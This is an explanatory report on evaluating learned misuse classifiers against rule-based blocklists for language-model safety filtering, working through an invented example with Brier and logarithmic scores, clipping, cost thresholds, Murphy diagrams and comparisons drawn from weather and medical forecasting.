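# Scoring learned safety filters and rule-based blocklists on one proper scale, and when the comparison is fair

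## What the two kinds of filter produce and what a proper scoring rule measures

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, try to stop people from using them for harm, such as planning a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. One way they do this is to screen each piece of text with software, then block it, reroute it or let it through. Two kinds of screening software are common. A *learned filter* is a trained model that scores each text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be misuse. A *blocklist* is a set of written rules, such as forbidden terms or patterns, that blocks or passes each text without giving a probability.

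A developer choosing between a learned filter and a blocklist could compare them using a proper scoring rule, one of a standard family of penalties for grading probabilities. Atmospheric scientists developed much of the method while checking weather forecasts. Such a rule can be applied directly to a learned filter's scores, but a blocklist's decisions must first be converted to probabilities, and each way of converting them rests on an assumption that can change which filter scores better.

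### From text to a score or a block

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes several learned filters that Google DeepMind tested for catching requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest is a linear probe. As Gemini processes a request, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products for each token, averages these sums over the request and adds a constant. The result, z, can be any number, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the scores fit the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. In use, a score above a chosen threshold triggers a countermeasure.

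Suppose the filter is meant to catch requests about pizza. For "What goes on a margherita?", z might be 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90. For "How do I bake rye bread?", z might be −3, which gives a score of 0.05.

A blocklist for the same job could hold the single term "pizza". It would let the margherita question through because the word isn't in it, and block a question about the history of the pizza emoji. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI documentation uses a list named "pizza" as its example. When a prompt matches the list, the developer receives the list's name and the value "true" for "filtered", but no estimate of how likely the prompt is to be a real violation. Entries can be exact terms or regular expressions (patterns that can match many strings), and customers can apply a list to prompts or to the model's replies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a similar exact-match word filter.

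OpenAI's moderation service, for example, returns both a number between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each category of harm. The documentation describes the number as the model's confidence. OpenAI advises developers to treat the numbers as signals for their own policies, and warns that these policies may need recalibration as the underlying model changes. A score of 0.60 from such a service therefore doesn't necessarily mean that 60 in 100 items with that score are harmful.

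Developers screen text when a request comes in, when the model produces output, and, much earlier, when they assemble training data. The proceedings *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) call screening a live system "online" and work such as curating training data "offline". According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic screens all of Claude's live traffic with a linear probe, which sends what it flags to a stronger classifier that evaluates each reply together with its prompt. OpenAI also screens GPT-5's thinking models for biological misuse in two stages, with a fast classifier followed by a reasoning model. This screening covers user messages, final output and tool calls (the commands by which a model operates other software).

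In published work, blocklists matter most for filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They first checked documents against a list of telltale terms, and about 92% of the documents in the main training set passed on that basis alone. At different stages of training, they either discarded every document the list caught or ran those documents through a learned filter and discarded only the ones that scored above a threshold. More recently, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese lab Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing that model's weights to the public.

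### Four counts and the rates they give

From here on, this report uses one invented example. A developer runs both filters on the same 10,000 requests, of which 100 are misuse. The *base rate*, the share of requests that are misuse, is 1%. The blocklist flags 55 requests, and each of the 10,000 falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is misuse and whether the blocklist flagged it.

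| | Misuse | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 50 (hits) | 5 (false alarms) | 55 |
| Passed | 50 (misses) | 9,895 (correct passes) | 9,945 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *hit rate*, also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of misuse items that a filter flags, here 50/100, or 50%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of benign items that it flags, here 5/9,900, or 0.05%. These two rates are calculated down the columns, and the next two across the rows. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are misuse, 50/55 = 0.909, and the *false omission rate* is the share of passed items that are misuse, 50/9,945 = 0.0050.

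The two directions are easy to confuse. A filter can be right in nine of every ten blocks and still let half the misuse through. The row rates also change with the base rate, even when the filter behaves the same way. If half the requests were misuse and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would rise to 0.999 and the false omission rate to 0.33.

Developers trade misses against false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers broad enough to block almost all biology queries, accepting many false alarms because a miss could be catastrophic. In the company's tests, an update that August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. That figure combines correct flags and false alarms, so it gives neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. Anthropic says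 it verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful content.

The learned filter in the example sorts the same requests into four groups by score. It scores 100 requests at 0.60, of which 60 are misuse; 200 at 0.10, of which 20 are misuse; 1,500 at 0.01, of which 15 are misuse; and 8,200 at 0.0006, of which 5 are misuse. Its error rates depend on where the developer sets the threshold. Blocking only the top group gives a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.40%. Blocking the top two groups raises these to 80% and 2.2%. At either threshold, the learned filter catches more misuse than the blocklist but also blocks many more innocent requests, so the rates alone do not show which is better. The rates also do not reflect differences among scores on the same side of the threshold.

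### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule assigns a penalty S(x, y) to each pair of a stated probability x and an outcome y, where y is 1 if the item turns out to be misuse and 0 if it is benign. Averaging the penalties over a test set gives the forecaster's score, and in the convention of Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so their signs run the other way.)

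Suppose the true probability of misuse is p. The rule is *proper* if no other stated number has a lower expected penalty than p. It is *strictly proper* if every other number has a higher expected penalty. A forecaster who believes the probability is p then has no reason to state anything else. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea at least to I. J. Good in 1952 and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

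The best-known strictly proper rule is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier: S(x, y) = (x − y)²

To see why it is strictly proper, take a request with probability p of being misuse and a filter that gives it a score of x. With probability p the penalty is (1 − x)², and with probability 1 − p it is x². The expected penalty is

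p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on x. The term (x − p)² is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise, so the true probability is the unique best answer. With p = 0.10, the expected penalty is 0.09 for stating 0.10, 0.10 for stating 0, and 0.34 for stating 0.60.

Absolute error, |x − y|, looks like an equally natural choice, and it fails. Its expected value is

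p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x,

a straight line in x. If p is below one half the line slopes upward, and the best answer is 0; if p is above one half the best answer is 1, as the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) ask students to show. With p = 0.10, the honest answer costs 0.18 and a flat 0 costs 0.10.

Proper scores matter even though a filter has no motive to misreport. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007), a paper on weather forecasting, argues that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts in an internally consistent way, whether or not anyone hopes to influence the forecaster. In the shared example, the learned filter has a mean absolute error of 0.0124, but a filter that gave every request a score of 0, and so never caught anything, would have a lower error of 0.0100. Absolute error, which is not a proper score, favours yes-or-no answers over graded ones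 regardless of their merits, so it is a particularly bad choice for comparing a learned filter with a blocklist.

Some scoring rules are proper but not strictly proper. One is the misclassification rate, which counts a mistake whenever the stated probability falls on the wrong side of one half. No answer has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster believes, but 0.51 and 0.99 always score the same.

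### Scoring the learned filter

The other widely used strictly proper rule is the *logarithmic score*, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic: S(x, y) = −y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x)

Kramár and colleagues train their probes by minimising log loss, also called cross-entropy. Such probes are therefore already trained with a proper scoring rule before anyone evaluates them with one.

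The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A misuse request with a score of 0.01 adds 0.98 to the Brier total, and one with a score of 0.0006 adds just under the maximum of 1.00 for a single item. The logarithmic penalties are 4.61 and 7.42. They grow without limit as the stated probability nears zero, and the penalty is infinite if an outcome declared impossible happens. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat that error as "an unforgivable sin". For rare and severe misuse, there is also a case for the harsher logarithmic penalty, since the difference between a risk of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,700 may matter a great deal and the Brier score barely reflects it.

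Summed over the 10,000 requests, the learned filter's penalties are as follows.

| Score | Requests | Misuse | Total Brier penalty | Total logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 24.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 20 | 18.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.01 | 1,500 | 15 | 14.9 | 84.0 |
| 0.0006 | 8,200 | 5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 61.8 | 258.3 |

Dividing by 10,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0062 and a logarithmic score of 0.0258. The 100 requests at the top, where the filter is least certain, contribute the most to the Brier score, while the 1,500 requests at 0.01 contribute the most to the logarithmic score.

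These scores need a reference point, because almost any forecast looks good when 99% of the items are benign. A useful reference is a constant forecast that gives every request the base rate, 1%. Its Brier score is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and its logarithmic score is 0.0560. Gneiting and Raftery describe the usual way to express improvement over a reference, a skill score, which is 0 for the reference forecast and 1 for a perfect one. The learned filter's skill score is a little over a third using the Brier score and a little over half using the logarithmic score. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, so it is safer to rank filters by their Brier or logarithmic scores.

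The Brier scores of two filters are directly comparable only when both are tested on the same items, because the score depends partly on how common misuse is in the test set. Where half the items are misuse, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so a capable filter tested there could score worse than a useless one tested at a base rate of 1%. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists comparing scores across test sets as a common error, along with believing that a model is worthless if it scores close to the constant forecast. If every item carried about the same risk, even perfect probabilities would score about the same as the constant forecast.

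Two proper scoring rules can rank forecasters differently even on the same items. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of solar flares and found that the Korean Space Weather Agency did better than Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193. Dublin did better on the logarithmic score, with 0.587, while the Korean agency's score was infinite.

### The missing probability

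A proper scoring rule needs a number x for every item, and the blocklist doesn't provide one. Anyone can turn a score of 0.60 into a block by choosing a threshold, but they can't recover a score from the blocklist's output, because a block could stand for 0.51 or 0.99. The same problem arises with the Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues also tested, which were prompted to judge requests and returned only a decision.

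A blocklist's decisions can be compared with a learned filter's probabilities in three ways. The most direct is to code the decisions as probabilities, 1 for a block and 0 for a pass, and score them like any other forecast. The second is to set aside probabilities, decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and compare the decisions each filter leads to. Kramár and colleagues do something close to this when they compare all their classifiers on a weighted sum of error rates that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The third is to estimate probabilities from the blocklist's record, giving each block the share of past blocks that were misuse and each pass the share of past passes that were misuse.

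## Treating a block as certainty of misuse and a pass as certainty of innocence

The most direct of the three approaches, *0/1 coding*, needs only the blocklist's decisions and the correct labels. It treats a block as a stated probability of 1 that the request is misuse and a pass as a probability of 0. Each request then falls into one of four cases.

| | Requests | Stated probability | Outcome | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
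|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Misses | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Correct passes | 9,895 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The Brier score becomes the error rate

With coded decisions, (x − y)² is 0 for every correct decision and 1 for every mistake. The average is therefore the *error rate*, the share of requests that the blocklist gets wrong: (5 + 50)/10,000 = 0.0055. The learned filter's Brier score is 0.0062, so the blocklist has the better score, but seven more mistakes in 10,000 requests would erase the difference.

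The blocklist scores better because nearly all of its blocks are correct. Those blocks add only 5 points to its Brier total, and the misuse it passes adds the other 50. The learned filter's top group contains more misuse, 60 requests, but also 40 benign ones. Scoring them all at 0.60 adds 0.16 for each misuse request and 0.36 for each benign one, or 24 points in all.

Absolute error, the improper score described earlier, would make this narrow win much wider. The blocklist's mean absolute error is also 0.0055, because its errors are all 0 or 1 and squaring doesn't change them. That is less than half the learned filter's 0.0124.

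### Resin's case for the Brier score

In *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, Resin (2023) asks how to compare classifiers that name a single class with those that give every class a probability. Resin treats a named class as a probability of 1 for that class and 0 for the others, which is 0/1 coding for any number of classes.

The Brier score in that paper sums the squared differences over all the classes. A wrong answer is then off by 1 for both the class it named and the true class, so the score is twice the error rate. If misuse and benign count as two classes, the blocklist scores 0.0110 and the learned filter 0.0124. The order is the same, but Brier scores in the two forms are not comparable with each other.

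Resin places a "top list" between the bare name and the full distribution. It gives the few most likely classes with their probabilities. To score it, Resin spreads the leftover probability evenly over the classes not listed. Resin proved that making a correct list longer never worsens its expected score. With the Brier score, a correct list that covers most of the probability also scores nearly as well in expectation as the full distribution. If the leftover probability is 6%, and every listed class is more likely than that, the list's expected score is less than 6% worse. The logarithmic score has no such guarantee.

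One of Resin's examples has five classes with probabilities of 0.50, 0.44, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Naming only the first class gives an expected Brier score of 1.00. Adding its probability improves the score to 0.69, listing the top two classes gives 0.587, and the full distribution gives 0.586. When the answer is nearly certain, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, naming only the more likely class scores just 1% worse than giving the full distribution. In both cases, naming a class without its probability gives an infinite expected logarithmic score.

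This is a good argument for using the Brier score when one side gives only decisions. It doesn't settle whether the comparison is fair, because all of Resin's predictions draw on the same knowledge, whereas a blocklist and a learned filter respond to different features of a request. Treating bare answers as certainties can still only worsen the expected score of whoever gives them. In the shared example, the blocklist scores better than the learned filter despite this disadvantage.

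Seismologists have had the same difficulty, since some earthquake forecasts are alarms and others are probabilities. The parimutuel gambling score, in which forecasters stake their probabilities against one another and share the pool, was one attempt to put both on a single scale. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. It can also mislead when each forecaster plays separately against a common reference. For example, if the true probability is 0.001 and the reference states 0.004, a forecast of 0 has a better expected score than the truth, and so would a pass coded as 0.

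### Infinite penalties and clipping

If a block counts as probability 1 of misuse and a pass as probability 0, a single wrong answer makes the blocklist's average logarithmic score infinite. A blocklist that makes one mistake in a million requests therefore gets the same score as one that is wrong half the time.

A common repair is to clip the probabilities, moving anything below a small number ε up to ε and anything above 1 − ε down to 1 − ε. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which deals with the confidence that AI agents report, clips at 0.000001. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, describes a related device with a limit of 0.001. Applying the same clip to both filters in the shared example gives these logarithmic scores:

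| Clip (ε) | Coded blocklist | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 0.0258 |
| 0.01 | 0.0353 | 0.0322 |
| 0.001 | 0.0390 | 0.0259 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0760 | 0.0258 |

The blocklist made the same 55 mistakes in every row. The penalty for each mistake is 6.9 at a clip of 0.001 and 13.8 at 0.000001, so the score mostly reflects a number that the analyst picked. The learned filter scores better than the blocklist at all three clips, but the blocklist's rank against a constant forecast of 1% depends on the clip. That forecast, which amounts to no filter, scores 0.0560. The blocklist does better than that at the first two clips and worse at the third.

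The blocklist's score is lowest, at 0.0341, when the clip equals its error rate of 0.0055. An analyst who sets the clip this way is estimating probabilities from the blocklist's record rather than coding its decisions. The estimate is also crude, because it uses the same error rate for blocks and passes.

*AlphaBet* uses a floor that raises only the probability given to what actually happened, and shows that this makes the score improper. Suppose a request has a true misuse probability of 0.0006. If it turns out to be misuse, stating 0 and stating 0.0006 both receive a penalty of 6.9, because the floor raises both to 0.001. If it turns out to be benign, stating 0 receives no penalty and stating 0.0006 receives a small one. The expected penalty is therefore lower for stating 0 (0.0041) than for stating the true probability (0.0047). Clipping at both ends avoids this fault, since 0 and 0.0006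 both become 0.001 and tie, but the score is then no longer strictly proper. The experiments in *AlphaBet* use the Brier score, which needs no floor.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that if some labels are wrong, clipped probabilities can get a better logarithmic score than the true ones. A better score after clipping therefore does not prove that the clipped probabilities are better.

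### A certainty that nobody claimed

An entry in a blocklist is an instruction. Whoever added "pizza" to the list may have known that it would block some innocent questions and accepted that. Coding a block as 1 and a pass as 0 turns the instruction into a claim that every request containing the word is certainly misuse and every other request is certainly innocent. The blocklist's score is then penalized for a claim that neither the software nor its author made.

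*The problem with the Brier score* argues that forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 should get the worst possible score, since one can never be completely certain. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, defends the logarithmic penalty by citing Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has never happened in n trials still gets a probability of 1/(n + 2). Machete also recommends the logarithmic score for rare events, such as droughts, where understating the risk does the most harm. These are good reasons to penalise a forecaster who chose to say 0, but they have much less force when the analyst supplied the 0.

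Comparisons of weather models raise a similar problem of fairness. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) note that AI weather models can train on the error measure that later ranks them, while physics-based models cannot. In their simulation, four forecasts used identical information and differed only in which summary they reported. The root mean squared error was 7.58 for the forecast that reported the mean and 12.46 for the one that reported the 90th percentile. Developers likewise often train learned filters on the logarithmic score, but nobody writes a blocklist with that score in mind, so part of any gap on it comes from the form of the output. Gneiting and colleagues still think it better in principle to name the score in advance, and offer their alternative for cases where doing so would put the competitors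 on an unequal footing.

The effect of treating blocks and passes as certain depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, stating x when the true probability is p adds (x − p)² to the expected penalty. If the shares of misuse among the blocklist's blocks and passes are taken as the true probabilities, the overstatement accounts for less than 1 of the blocklist's 55 penalty points. The rest would remain whatever probabilities were assigned to its blocks and passes. Serafini and colleagues point out that the Brier score is lenient at the low end. When the true probability is below one half, stating 0 gives a lower expected penalty than stating anything more than twice the true probability. For a request with a 1% risk of misuse, stating 0 therefore scores better on average than stating 3%.

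The objection therefore rules out the logarithmic score for coded decisions but has little effect on the Brier comparison in this example. It would matter more for a blocklist with poor precision. If only 60% of its blocks were correct, treating each block as certain would add 0.16 points per block.

### Judging a block as an action

One reply to the objection, which would fully justify 0/1 coding, is that a block is an action. A user whose request is blocked doesn't care how confident the software was, and neither does the victim of an attack that got through. On this view, developers should judge a blocklist by its mistakes, as 0/1 coding does.

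The reply is sound but incomplete, because counting mistakes gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm. *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (Gneiting, 2017) proves that choosing the likelier category is best for every set of probabilities only if all mistakes are equally bad. A request with a 10% chance of being misuse is probably innocent, yet a developer should block it if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Gneiting quotes textbook writers who would be "hard pressed to find an application" where all mistakes are equally bad. Developers of safety filters also weight mistakes unequally. Anthropic accepted many false alarms on biology to avoid misses, while Google DeepMind's tests of cyberattack probes gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

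The equal weights come from the Brier score itself. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* also uses a bounded rule called Beta(2,4), which gives a coded miss a penalty of 1/30 and a coded false alarm a penalty of 1/60. An analyst who scores coded decisions with a bounded proper rule therefore sets the weight of misses relative to false alarms, knowingly or not.

If a developer judges the blocklist by its actions, the learned filter should be judged the same way, which means turning its scores into decisions. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The learned filter then blocks the 100 requests it scores highest and passes the rest, making 40 false alarms and 40 misses. Its error rate is 0.0080, against the blocklist's 0.0055. For a developer who does regard the two mistakes as equally bad, this comparison is fair, and the blocklist is the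 better filter.

The error rate is the misclassification rate described earlier, which is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability p is below one half, every stated number below one half has an expected penalty of p, and every number above one half has a larger expected penalty of 1 − p. Stating the true probability therefore minimizes the expected penalty, but many other numbers do equally well. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy (1 minus the error rate) as a sanity check but never as the primary measure for yes-or-no questions. The weakness is worst for rare events. In the shared example, 9,900 of the learned filter's 10,000 scores lie below one half, and rearranging them in any order would not change its error rate.

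Converting the learned filter's scores to 0 or 1 at a cutoff of 0.5 worsens its Brier total from 61.8 to 80. Of the 18-point increase, 16 points come from raising the top group's score from 0.60 to 1, and 2 come from lowering another group's score from 0.10 to 0. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries and machine learning practitioners, objects to classifiers that output only yes or no because they discard information and make the decision too early.

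The Brier total understates the practical loss. Before the cut, 20 of the 40 misuse requests that the filter would pass were among the 200 requests scored at 0.10, so a reviewer could find them by reading those 200. After the cut, all 40 are somewhere among 9,900 passes with identical scores, and a developer who decides that misses are worse than wrongful blocks can no longer lower the threshold.

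## Comparing both filters at a stated cost of error

A developer who thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm, or the reverse, can state how much worse and compare the filters on that basis. The comparison needs only block-or-pass decisions from the blocklist, and it uses the learned filter's scores as a developer would in practice, to decide what to block.

### From costs to a decision threshold

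Suppose a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, each compared with making the right decision. If a request has probability p of being misuse, blocking it costs (1 − p)F on average and passing it costs pM. Blocking is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M) = θ.

This θ is the *decision threshold*. One miss then counts as (1 − θ)/θ false alarms, which is nine at θ = 0.10, one at 0.50 and a quarter at 0.80. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be scaled to add up to 1. A false alarm then costs θ and a miss costs 1 − θ, and the *cost at a threshold* is

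(θ × false alarms + (1 − θ) × misses) / number of requests.

Meteorologists derive the same threshold from the cost of protection and the loss it prevents. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) describes a user who can pay C for protection against bad weather and who loses L if unprotected when it strikes. Needless protection wastes C, and a missed event costs L − C more than acting on a perfect forecast would have, so the threshold is C/L. The same reasoning applies to a filter that sends requests to a human reviewer. If a review costs $2 and catching a misuse request saves $100, any request with more than a 2% chance of being misuse is worth reviewing.

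Published error weights can be misleading about the threshold when they apply to error rates rather than individual errors. Kramár and colleagues also use their weighted error rates to set their probes' thresholds, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on benign requests that resemble misuse. In the shared example, one extra miss raises the miss rate by 1/100, while one extra false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by only 1/9,900. Ignoring the smallest weight, a miss therefore counts as much as 9.9 false alarms, even though its weight is a tenth as large, and θ is 0.092. If half the requests were misuse, the same weights would make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, and θ would be 0.91.

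### The example at every threshold

The blocklist produces 5 false alarms and 50 misses at every threshold, so its cost per 10,000 requests is 5θ + 50(1 − θ), or 50 − 45θ.

The learned filter blocks every request that scores above θ, so its errors depend on θ. When θ is between 0.10 and 0.60, the filter blocks only the top group, which results in 40 false alarms and 40 misses. The cost is 40θ + 40(1 − θ) = 40 throughout that range. When θ is between 0.01 and 0.10, the filter also blocks the second group, and the cost is 20 + 200θ. When θ is above 0.60, it blocks nothing.

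| θ | False alarms that equal one miss | Blocklist | Learned filter | Block nothing | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.6 | 22.0 | 99.0 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 47.8 | 30.0 | 95.0 | 495 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 990 |
| 0.222 | 3.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 77.8 | 2,200 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 4,950 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 7,920 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 9,405 |

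The two costs are equal where 50 − 45θ = 40, at θ = 0.222. Below that, the learned filter is better, so it suits a developer who considers a miss worse than 3.5 false alarms. Between 0.222 and 0.909, the blocklist is better. Above 0.909, a developer considers one false alarm worse than ten misses. The learned filter is better again there, but only because it blocks nothing, so that developer has no use for either filter.

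The blocklist is worth using only if the threshold θ is between 0.0050, its false omission rate, and 0.909, its precision. Compared with blocking nothing, its 50 hits reduce the total loss by 50(1 − θ) and its 5 false alarms add 5θ, so it does better only if θ is below 0.909. Compared with blocking everything, it does better only if θ is above 0.0050. At that lower limit, a miss counts as much as about 198 false alarms. For any blocklist, the limits are its own false omission rate and precision. In practice, Anthropic's first biology classifiers for Claude Fable 5 came close to blocking everything for one subject.

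A *Murphy diagram* plots the cost at every threshold from 0 to 1. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues proposed the name in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015). The blocklist's line is straight, and the learned filter's line bends at each of its four scores. If one filter's line lies below the other's at every threshold, that filter does better on every proper scoring rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a case among their solar-flare forecasts, where the US weather agency NOAA beat the Korean agency whatever the intended use. When the lines cross, as they do here, each filter does better on some proper scoring rules.

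### What the Brier and logarithmic scores assume about costs

Apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of the costs at all thresholds. Ehm and colleagues credit this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Schervish (1989).

The Brier score weights every threshold equally. A misuse request with a score of x is a miss at every threshold θ from x to 1, at a cost of 1 − θ each time, which adds up to (1 − x)²/2. A benign request with the same score is a false alarm at every threshold θ below x, at a cost of θ each time, which adds up to x²/2. Both totals are half the Brier penalty, so the Brier score is twice the average cost across all thresholds.

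Weighting each threshold θ by 1/(θ(1 − θ)) instead turns the two totals into the logarithmic penalties −ln x and −ln(1 − x). This weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.50 and 101 at 0.01, and it grows without limit towards 0 and 1. The blocklist's cost stays close to 50 as θ approaches 0, so the weighted total is infinite, which is the logarithmic score that 0/1 coding produced.

Averaged over all thresholds, the blocklist has a loss of 27.5 and the learned filter has a loss of 30.9. Doubling these figures gives the Brier totals of 55 and 61.8. The blocklist has the better Brier score because its loss is lower over 69% of the threshold range and the score weights the whole range equally. In half of that range, a false alarm counts as worse than a miss, a weighting few developers would choose for a filter against biological weapons.

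Some papers, including one by Dimitriadis and colleagues, double the cost at every threshold. The area under the curve then equals the Brier score, and the curve's height at 0.50 equals the error rate. Doubling never changes which filter has the lower cost, but figures from different papers may differ by a factor of two.

Medical statisticians have objected to weighting both kinds of error equally. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, considered a hypothetical cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients, where missing the spread is far worse than operating needlessly. One test catches 95% of cases of spread but clears only 50% of patients without it, while another catches 50% and clears 95%. With results coded as 0 or 1, the first test has a Brier score of 0.41 and the second 0.14. Lower is better,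 so the second test scores better even though it misses half the cases.

Assel and colleagues recommend *net benefit* instead, the measure behind the decision curves that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. As *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains, it compares a test with treating everyone or no one, across a range of thresholds:

net benefit = hits/n − (false alarms/n) × θ/(1 − θ),

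where n is the number of patients. At a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the other 0.098. (The formula printed in that paper uses hit and false-alarm rates, but its results use shares of all patients, as here.)

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, proved that net benefit equals the base rate minus C/(1 − θ), where C is the cost at threshold θ. Cost and net benefit therefore rank filters identically at any single threshold. Net benefit may be easier to explain, because its unit is a hit. At θ = 0.10, the learned filter is worth as much as a filter that makes 55.6 hits per 10,000 requests with no false alarms, and the blocklist is worth as much as one that makes 49.4.

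Flores and colleagues accept the criticism of equal weights. They still average the cost, but propose doing so only over thresholds that someone might plausibly hold, such as 5% to 20%. Over that range the blocklist's average cost is 44.4 and the learned filter's is 38.3, so the learned filter does better. This method suits a developer who can't name a single threshold but can rule most of them out. (They equate the full Brier score with the plain average of the undoubled cost, but it is twice that average.) Researchers seldom weight errors so carefully. In a review of 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences, carried out by a language model, accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and proper scoring rules were rare.

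### Thunderstorm outlooks against probability forecasts

Each morning, a team of meteorologists at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology issues a thunderstorm outlook in one of three categories: "nil" for a chance below 9.5%, "possible" from 9.5% to 29.5%, and "likely" above that. The bureau also produces percentage forecasts for the same places and days. It compared the two kinds of forecast over the tropical seas north of Australia for the summer of 2022–23 in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024).

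They used the FIRM score (for "fixed risk multicategorical"), which Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths had developed for tiered warnings. It adds up the penalties at the category boundaries, which here are 9.5% and 29.5% and have equal weights. With the penalties doubled, a storm adds 3.22 points after a "nil" outlook and 1.41 after "possible". A day without storms adds 0.78 after "likely" and 0.19 after "possible". Each percentage forecast is penalized according to the category it falls in, so no one has to invent a probability for the word "possible".

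The table shows the team's average score minus each percentage forecast's average score, in thousandths of a point, for forecasts one day ahead. Lower scores are better, so a negative number means the team did better.

| Percentage forecast | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Official public forecast | −57.10 | −74.67 to −39.53 |
| AutoFcst (automated) | −53.79 | −71.24 to −36.34 |
| CalTS-New (research version) | 1.25 | −14.96 to 17.47 |

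The team clearly beat two of the percentage forecasts, AutoFcst and the official forecast, but only matched the third, CalTS-New, which was better calibrated. This is weak evidence that categories are better than percentages. AutoFcst predicted storms too often in this region, and its Brier score was no better than that of a constant forecast. It was also available about four hours before the team issued its outlook. The official forecast began as AutoFcst, and meteorologists adjusted it to match the outlook. They then raised many values to 30% wherever rain was likely enough, which moved them across the upper boundary and probably explains much of the official forecast's loss to the team.

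The choice of boundaries also affected the comparison. Meteorologists often kept official forecasts just below 30%, which made those forecasts worse than AutoFcst for anyone with a threshold between 22% and 29%. With the actual boundaries, the weights determined which forecast scored better. Loveday and colleagues note that with boundaries of 9.5% and 35%, the official forecast would have beaten AutoFcst whatever the weights.

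### Pass, review or block

A safety filter can also have three outcomes, if some requests go to a human reviewer. The developer then needs a threshold for review, θ₁, a higher one for blocking, θ₂, and weights w₁ and w₂ for how much each matters. Taggart and colleagues give the penalties for forecasts in three categories, which here become:

| Decision | Benign | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | w₁(1 − θ₁) + w₂(1 − θ₂) |
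| Review | w₁θ₁ | w₂(1 − θ₂) |
| Block | w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ | 0 |

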